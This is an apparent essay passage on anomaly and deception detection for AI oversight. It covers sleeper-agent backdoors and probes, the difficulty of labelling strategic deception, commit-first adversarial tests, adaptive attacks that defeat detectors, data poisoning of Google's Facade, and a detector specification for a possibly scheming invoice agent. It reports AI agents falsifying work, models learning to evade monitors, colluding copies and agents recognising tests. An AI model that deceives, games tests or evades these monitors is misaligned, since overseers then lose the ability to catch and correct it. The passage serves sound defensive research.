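Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, explains why planted behaviour can be misleading. Researchers repeatedly train a backdoored model to misbehave, whereas a scheming model would have had no practice before its first betrayal. The planted behaviour may therefore leave traces in the network that a real betrayal wouldn't.

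The difference can also affect which defences look good. Jenner gives the example of a common defence against backdoors, training the model further on trusted data in the hope that it forgets the planted behaviour. This makes no sense against a scheming model, because it only repeats the kind of ordinary training the model has already been through. A researcher who tested the defence only on backdoors might still recommend it.

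Jenner accepts that every benchmark with known answers might be a poor substitute for the real problem, and that this might be hard to discover. He suggests looking for methods that do well on many different benchmarks. This matters because detectors that looked promising on another model were close to chance on several tasks with Llama.

Detectors can also be tested on differences that already exist in ordinary models. ARC suggests using cases where a character in a story gets a factual question wrong. Sometimes the model writes the wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, and sometimes because it thinks the character wouldn't know or would lie. If the trusted set contains only the first kind, a good detector should flag the second. This removes Jenner's objection because nobody has to plant the difference, but the model still has no reason to hide it.

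### Detecting deception

More recently, researchers have tried to detect deception directly, for example with Apollo Research's deception probes (2025) and in a November 2025 study in which Anthropic tested lie-detection techniques on a varied collection of dishonest models. Those models were "model organisms", which researchers create to study a particular kind of misbehaviour, so Jenner's objection applies to them too.

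Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the main obstacle to evaluating these detectors is that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

It is difficult to tell strategic deception from a learned habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by looking obviously sceptical and seeing whether the dog gives up. Similarly, the sleeper agents might be trying to deceive someone or might only be responding to a date in their prompts. Researchers can make small changes to a model's prompt and see how its behaviour changes, but this takes careful work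 for every kind of example.

Models also readily play roles. Many researchers, including those at Apollo, have used fictional scenarios that encourage deception because it has been hard to get models to deceive anyone in their normal role. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model in such a scenario intends to deceive. They also found that a prompt sometimes seems to change what a model believes, in which case a false statement may be honest.

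Such labelling errors can make a test worthless. Suppose a tester collects 100 examples labelled as deception, of which 95 are role-play and five are strategic. A detector that recognises only role-play would miss all five strategic examples, which are the ones that matter, but its measured miss rate would be only 5%.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could try to detect any statement that a model believes to be false, whatever its motive, or they could label examples using the model's written reasoning. They could also train deceptive models on purpose, look for deception in real use, or hope that a detector developed on simple cases will work on harder ones. Smith and colleagues think these approaches are valuable but not sufficient on their own.

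*AgentDecept* (2026) tests AI agents under pressure and uses deception that arose in their own work, including records of Google's Gemini falsifying things. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 on these records. It caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification when its threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns (single steps in an agent's work), but only 18.9% when the threshold flagged 1%.

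The 2% false-alarm rate may also understate how often honest records raise false alarms, because it is measured per turn, while the detection rate is measured per record. If an honest record had 20 turns, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about a third of honest records would contain at least one.

In this experiment, the researchers replayed Gemini's records through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probe read that model's internal activity rather than Gemini's. This helps an operator who distrusts the monitored model, because that model can influence the detector only through what it writes and does. But the result isn't evidence that a probe can catch a model by reading that model's own activity.

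The experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Who produced the anomalies? | Could the source react to the detector? | What did the researchers measure? | What does the result support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quirky models, two names | Researchers, by training the models | No | Average AUROC of 0.95 | An average-case claim, weakened by the names |
| Quirky models, 32 names | Researchers, by training the models | No | Best average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama | An average-case claim for some models and tasks |
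| Adversarial images | An attack on the image classifier | No, it targeted only the classifier | AUROC of about 0.8, or chance on a robust classifier | An average-case claim about attackers unaware of the detector |
| Faked measurements | Researchers' templates and GPT-4 | No | AUROC for real against faked successes | An average-case comparison of techniques |
| Sleeper agents | Researchers, by training in a backdoor | No | AUROC above 0.99 | An average-case claim about this kind of backdoor |
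| Falsifying agents | Gemini, under pressure | No, the probe read finished records | AUROC of 0.979, with 56.8% caught at the 2% threshold | An average-case claim about similar agents |

### Committing to the detector first

Paul Christiano proposed a harder test in ARC's 2022 article on mechanistic anomaly detection. It gives the adversary the last move:

1. The defender commits to a procedure for detecting backdoors.
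2. The attacker, who can now take that procedure into account, decides how to insert a backdoor. The model must still behave normally on a clean set of inputs.
3. The defender's procedure receives the model, the clean set and a new input, and has to decide whether the input is setting off the backdoor.

This is a practical version of the order of play in the backdoor game that ARC later analysed. Christiano thinks reliable wins by the defenders would be meaningful evidence that they can tell different mechanisms apart inside a model. He expects the task to be much easier than static detection, which was the task in the Trojan Detection Challenge contest.

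None of the experiments in the table followed this order. Anthropic published its sleeper agents in January 2024 and the probes that detect them in April, so the backdoor could not have been designed to avoid the probes. EleutherAI came slightly closer to Christiano's test by developing its detectors on Mistral and holding back Llama to check them. Performance fell sharply on some tasks, including city populations, where Llama had learned Bob's rule, even though nobody had designed the Llama models to defeat the detectors. An attacker free to choose the model could presumably have lowered performance at least as much.

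A commit-first test would still not provide a worst-case guarantee, because each attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case miss rate. If ten teams attack a detector and the most successful gets 4% of its triggers through, the worst-case miss rate is at least 4%, and an eleventh team might get everything through. How much evidence a defender's win provides therefore depends on the attackers' skill and effort, as with the weak adaptive attacks that Tramèr criticised.

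Jenner also suggests testing a detector by searching for inputs that evade it and by training models to evade it. He points out that many versions of these tests would be harder than some uses require, so a detector could fail them and still be useful. Training a model against a monitor of its written output can teach the model to evade the monitor, as in a loan-application experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss. Jenner lists as an open question how far detectors inside the network have the same weakness.

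## Is a detector built for the strongest adversary also the best for weaker ones?

A guarantee against a strong adversary also limits how much a detector misses against a weaker one, but it doesn't limit false alarms. A detector built for the strongest adversary may flag so many harmless cases that nobody can use it.

### The case for planning for the strongest adversary

Suppose *A* is the set of strategies open to a strong adversary and *B* is the set open to a weaker one. If *A* includes everything in *B*, the detector's worst miss rate can only be the same or lower against the weaker adversary:

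> If B ⊆ A, then Worst(B) ≤ Worst(A)

Cryptographers assume a powerful eavesdropper because a defense that works against a strong adversary should also work against weaker ones. Shlegeris calls this the argument from generality. For example, a message authentication code designed to stop forgers also catches random noise.

However, the code has an advantage over most anomaly detectors because it never rejects an intact message from someone with the right key, so planning for a stronger adversary adds no false alarms. A detector that learns from examples has to judge how strange a normal case can be. Making it strict enough to stop an adversary who can imitate normal cases more closely usually means flagging more normal cases too.

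The inequality also requires that the stronger adversary can do everything the weaker one can. An attacker who knows everything about an image detector may still be able to make only tiny changes to each pixel. A guarantee against that attacker wouldn't cover a hospital's new scanner, which can make every image much brighter, even though the attacker may seem stronger.

### Christiano's cautious rule

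In ARC's article on mechanistic anomaly detection, Paul Christiano proposes a rule for deciding whether a diamond appears safe for a normal reason. Suppose *N* separate mechanisms can make it appear safe, and mechanism *k* accounts for a share *p_k* of the trusted cases. Some mechanisms may be bad, such as tampering with the cameras, but the operator doesn't know which. The operator assumes only that the bad ones together account for less than a small share *ε* of the trusted set. The rule works as follows:

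1. Call a set of mechanisms "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − *ε* of the trusted cases.
2. For a new case, work out how much of the result each plausibly good set explains.
3. Accept the case as normal only if every one of these sets explains it.

If a single mechanism *j* is responsible for the new case, the rule becomes very simple. The set of all the other mechanisms accounts for 1 − *p_j* of the trusted cases, so it is plausibly good whenever *p_j* is no greater than *ε*. It doesn't explain the new case, so the detector should:

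> Raise an alarm if p_j ≤ ε

This catches tampering, which is rarer than *ε* by assumption, but it also flags every harmless mechanism that is equally rare. There are at most *N* of those, and each accounts for at most *ε* of normal cases, so:

> False-positive rate ≤ N × ε

Assuming an adversary who has already tampered more often raises the limit on false alarms. With 1,000 mechanisms and an *ε* of one in a million, the rule flags at most 0.1% of normal cases. If the operator fears that tampering might be 100 times as common in the trusted set, *ε* has to rise to one in 10,000, and the rule could flag up to 10% of normal cases.

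In Christiano's example of a billion equally important mechanisms, with an *ε* of one in a billion, the rule flags every normal case. If a new case depends on mechanism number 79,927,168, the other 999,999,999 mechanisms still account for exactly 1 − *ε* of the trusted cases, so they form a plausibly good set that doesn't explain the new case. The same is true of every other mechanism.

Halving *ε* would remove all of these alarms, because a plausibly good set could no longer leave out a whole mechanism. But this is safe only if tampering accounts for less than one in two billion trusted cases. Christiano's other suggestion is to have the AI choose plans so that each mechanism occurs about as often as it does in the trusted set, which should keep tampering rare too.

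### When a good defence looks like tampering

Christiano thinks the problem is more severe when the operator wants the AI to do something new. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tried to steal it, because the AI stopped a thief, or because somebody tampered with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no robberies, it has no examples of the AI stopping a thief or of tampering, so the rule flags both, and no choice of *ε* can separate them.

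Nobody can yet predict how often this would happen. An operator might get one such alarm a decade or one for every new drill. Suppose a thief brings a drill slightly different from any in the trusted set, and the AI stops it in the usual way. A detector with a narrow definition of "the usual way" would raise an alarm, while one with a broad definition would not. If the thief brought a machine based on unfamiliar physics and the AI invented another machine to defeat it, even a detector with a fairly broad definition would probably raise an alarm.

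Christiano argues that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still do better than any person. It might protect the diamond in a way no human could understand, as long as the diamond stayed in view for the usual reason. But one reader, Vaniver, commented on ARC's article that in the typical important case, people want the AI to do things for unusual reasons. If that is right, a strict detector would hinder the AI when it was most useful.

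### Looking for sensors that disagree

Christiano's proposed remedy uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the AI stops a thief, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is still there. If a thief tampers with both sensors, their readings agree only because of the tampering.

Under the revised rule, an explanation is eligible only if it accounts for at least 1 − *ε* of the agreement between the sensors on the trusted set and for each sensor's reading separately in the new case. The detector picks the eligible explanation that accounts for the least agreement between the sensors in the new case, and raises an alarm if that explanation leaves the agreement unexplained.

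When a clever defence keeps the diamond safe, the explanation must include that fact to account for the camera's reading. It must also include the fact that a safe diamond makes both sensors read normally, because that is why they agreed on the trusted set. Together these facts explain the agreement, so the detector raises no alarm. When a robber tampers with the sensors, an explanation can include the robber fooling the camera and fooling the plate but leave out the connection between the two. The agreement then looks like a coincidence, and the detector raises an alarm.

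Engineers have a similar idea for physical systems controlled by computers. Bonczek (2021) considers an attacker who feeds false readings to a system's sensors and knows the system well enough to make the existing detector behave as if nothing were wrong. Hiding this way leaves traces that contradict the engineers' model of the system, and the proposed monitor looks for these while the system runs. The monitor depends on a good model of the system, which an operator is unlikely to have for everything an AI might do to protect a vault.

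A more direct test for tampering would be to predict what the sensors would show if the AI carried out only some of its planned actions. Half of an honest defence might fail, but then both sensors would show that the diamond was gone. Half of a tampering plan might fool the camera and not the plate. This test has several weaknesses:

- **Too many combinations.** A plan with 50 actions has about 10^15 possible subsets, although a good search might need to check only a few of them.
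- **Delegation.** The AI could hire someone to tamper with both sensors. Removing the hiring removes all of the tampering, so the sensors never disagree.
- **Honest protection of the sensors.** Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and fake both readings, and the AI prevents all of this. With half of its actions removed, the robber might take the diamond and fake only one reading. The sensors would disagree, and the test would flag an honest AI.

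Removing parts of the explanation instead of whole actions might solve the delegation problem, because the hired person's work on each sensor would be a separate part. But an honest defence also depends on facts such as gravity staying constant, and it is unclear what the sensors should show if those facts are removed. ARC mostly set the two-sensor idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

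### USAD: a harmless shift and two kinds of attacker

Researchers can measure how well an existing detector performs against different adversaries. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for adversarial images. Its detector compares a batch of recent images with a trusted set, using two measurements of a classifier's internal features. VD is how widely the features vary across the batch, and PCD is how each image's features change when the detector adds random noise to the image. USAD combines the two. Each detector's threshold limits false alarms to 5% of batches if the recent images come from the same distribution as the trusted ones.

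The table shows the share of adversarial batches each detector caught on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255. The ordinary attacker tries only to fool the classifier, while the adaptive attacker also tries to lower the detector's score.

| Detector | Ordinary attack, 10 adversarial images | Adaptive attack, 10 adversarial images | Ordinary attack, 10 adversarial images among 40 clean ones |
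|---|---|---|---|
| VD | 100% | 18.6% | 77.8% |
| PCD | 48.6% | 38.8% | 6.6% |
| USAD | 100% | 81.8% | 35.0% |

The detector that did best against the strongest attacker in the table was not the best against every weaker one. PCD is a better choice than VD against the adaptive attacker, but VD is better against the ordinary one. USAD, which combines the two, works very well when every image in the batch is adversarial. When only a fifth of the images are adversarial, it catches fewer than half as many batches as VD alone.

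The first adaptive attack wasn't the strongest possible either. USAD caught every batch of 50 images from that attack but only 44.8% of those from another attack, so its worst-case miss rate for batches of 50 is at least 55%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a harmless shift, using CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs, and compared it with adversarial images from an attacker who did not adapt to the detector. PCD flagged 7.8% of CIFAR-10.1 batches and VD flagged 9.8%, both above the intended 5% limit. Both caught every adversarial batch. When the researchers raised the thresholds so that only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches were flagged, the detectors still caught more than 99.5% of the adversarial ones.

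This is good evidence that tolerating a small harmless shift only slightly weakens detection of an ordinary attacker. It could weaken detection of an adaptive attacker much more, because a higher threshold leaves more images that can escape detection. Whether the shift was harmless is also debatable, since classifiers tend to lose accuracy on new test images for CIFAR-10, and an operator might want to know about that loss.

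### Facade: ageing, attacks and poisoned data

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that Google has used since 2018 to find employees who misuse their access, or whose accounts somebody else is using. It scores each visit to a document, data table or internal website. One neural network summarises the employee, using information such as their team, meetings and code reviews. Another summarises the resource, using the list of people who have opened it before. The detector rates a visit as more suspicious the further apart the two summaries are.

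Google trains Facade on past visits, which it assumes are normal, and on artificial ones that pair one employee with something a different employee opened. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this teaches the detector to rank visits by a quantity called lift, with the lowest values the most suspicious:

> lift = P(action and context) / ( P(action) × P(context) )

Here the action is opening a particular resource, and the context is the information Facade has about the employee. Suppose a design document accounts for one in a million visits across the company, one in 1,000 visits by engineers on the project, and one in 100 million visits by an unrelated sales team. Its lift is then 1,000 for the engineers and 0.01 for the sales team. Facade should therefore flag a salesperson who opens the document but not an engineer who does, even though the document is rarely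 opened across the company. Scoring by lift is one way to reduce false alarms on harmless novelty.

To simulate attacks, 15 Google employees spent two weeks using methods of their choice to look for sensitive information outside their normal work, on subjects such as unreleased hardware and AI research. Investigators linked 980 visits to these attacks. The most suspicious of them ranked in the top three per million of all visits. If analysts had checked the top one in 10,000 visits, they would have found almost 10% of the hardware visits, and at least one visit for three of the four subjects. But Google records about 10 billion visits a year, so analysts would have to check about 2,700 a day.

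Ranking people instead of single visits was much more practical. With ten investigations a day, Facade found three or four of the 15 attackers. Keeping false alarms manageable at a company with more than 100,000 employees meant missing the other 11 or 12.

To test how Facade ages, the researchers trained versions of it on data that ended between 0 and 365 days before the attacks. At the low false-positive rates that matter to Google, the oldest version did about as well as the newest. They also poisoned the training data with copies of the attackers' visits labelled as normal. With up to four copies of each visit, Facade could still detect the attacks if analysts checked one visit in 100,000. With 16 copies, analysts had to check one in 10,000. With 256 copies, Facade did worse than random guessing.

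One detector therefore handled a year of ordinary change, human attackers and a small amount of poisoning. However, the volunteers were asked to find information, not to evade Facade. The paper discusses how an attacker might influence the score and argues that doing so would attract attention, but it tests only the poisoning.

Some of Facade's low false-positive rate comes from assuming a weaker adversary. If several people with similar jobs open similar things at about the same time, Facade ignores the activity, because an attacker would find it hard to take over several accounts. For requests to internal websites and services, ignoring such activity reduced the lowest false-positive rates more than 20-fold.

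The assumption is reasonable for people but risky for AI agents, which may be copies of a single model. A filter like this might have treated the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face as shared work. An operator worried about collusion between copies would have to remove the filter and accept many more false alarms. Facade doesn't cover AI agents, because it describes each user through human colleagues. It also can't detect an employee who misuses files that belong to their normal work.

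### One strict detector or several?

An operator could run a single strict detector for all sources of anomalies or a separate detector for each source. Separate detectors can use different measurements and thresholds. Their false alarms add up, but three detectors that each flag 1% of normal cases together flag at most 3%.

The better reason to separate these sources is that each needs a different response. If ordinary change has made the model less accurate, the operator should collect new labels and retrain it. If an attacker is sending forged invoices, the operator should block them. If the model itself may be stealing, the operator should stop it and investigate.

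The wrong response can do more harm than the anomaly. Retraining a detector on an attacker's inputs because they look like ordinary change adds the attack to the trusted set, and Facade's results show that enough copies of an attack there can make a detector useless. Blocking every unusual invoice also blocks invoices from honest suppliers who have changed banks. Retraining a possibly scheming model until it stops triggering alarms may only teach it to evade the detector.

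Practical advice tends to favour several layers of defence. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference* recommends combining anomaly detectors with detectors for known attacks, which raise few false alarms but miss new attacks. It also advises letting only authorised administrators retrain the detectors. Zhou and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm from their batch detector by slowing the source of the inputs, running more intensive checks or sending the inputs to a person.

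Separate detectors may still share the same blind spots, as EleutherAI found when it combined several detectors that use a network's activity. Separate detectors also give an adversary a reason to look like a less serious problem. A scheming agent whose thefts looked like scanning errors might face only retraining.

To prevent this, the operator can start with the same response to every alarm about a particular case, whichever detector raised it. The operator holds the case, keeps it out of the trusted set, and has a person look for the cause before doing anything else. This is practical only if there are few alarms, so each detector still needs a strict limit on its false positives.

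### A specification for the invoice agent

Suppose the company's invoice agent makes 100 payments a day. The bank still limits it to $20,000 a day, and the accountant still checks every payment each evening. The company might specify its detectors as follows:

| | Ordinary change | Forged invoices | The agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted set | The last 10,000 payments that the accountant has checked | Invoices from suppliers whose details the company has confirmed by phone | Payments that the accountant has matched to an order and a delivery without the agent's help |
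| Adversary's knowledge | There is no adversary | The detector's design and threshold, and the result of each attempt | Anything in its training, perhaps including how to recognise a test |
| Adversary's powers | None | Can write any invoice, up to 20 a month, but can't change the trusted set | Can choose any payment, explain it falsely and work with other copies, but can't change the bank's limit or the accountant's records |
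| Limit on false alarms | A 5% chance of any false alarm over the monitor's lifetime | 1% of honest invoices | 1% of honest payments |
| Limit on misses | Must notice within 30 days if the error rate rises by five percentage points | 1% of forgeries | None; the company assumes that the detector may miss every theft |
| Evidence accepted | A proof for false alarms, and replays of past changes for misses | No misses in 300 independent forgeries by testers who know the detector | Staged thefts to test the detector, and attempts by security testers to get around the bank's limit |
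| Response to an alarm | Find the cause, label recent cases and retrain | Hold the payment, phone the supplier and block the sender if the invoice is false | Hold the payment; if there is no honest explanation, suspend every copy, keep the logs and investigate before retraining |

The detectors for forged invoices and for the agent would each raise about one false alarm a day, which the accountant can probably handle. The monitor for ordinary change can use Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, because the accountant's evening checks provide the labels it needs.

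By the rule of three, 300 forgery tests without a miss support a miss rate of at most 1%. An attacker who made 20 attempts a month would then have at most about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. Each success costs at most $20,000 if the accountant notices it by the evening, so the expected loss is at most $4,000 a month. If the attacker found a kind of forgery that the testers hadn't tried, every attempt might succeed, but the company would lose no more than $20,000 before the accountant noticed and could stop further payments.

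The specification sets no miss rate for thefts by the agent, because a scheming agent might recognise the tests and behave well. The detector is still worth running because it could catch a careless theft within minutes instead of at the end of the day. But the company relies on the bank and the accountant to protect it against a careful theft, so the security testers concentrate on the limit.

If the company raised the limit to $2 million a day, the same 1% miss rate for forgeries would allow an expected loss of up to $400,000 a month. The company could reduce this loss with a better detector and more tests. It would also be risking $2 million a day on the agent's honesty, and more staged thefts would do little to justify that risk.
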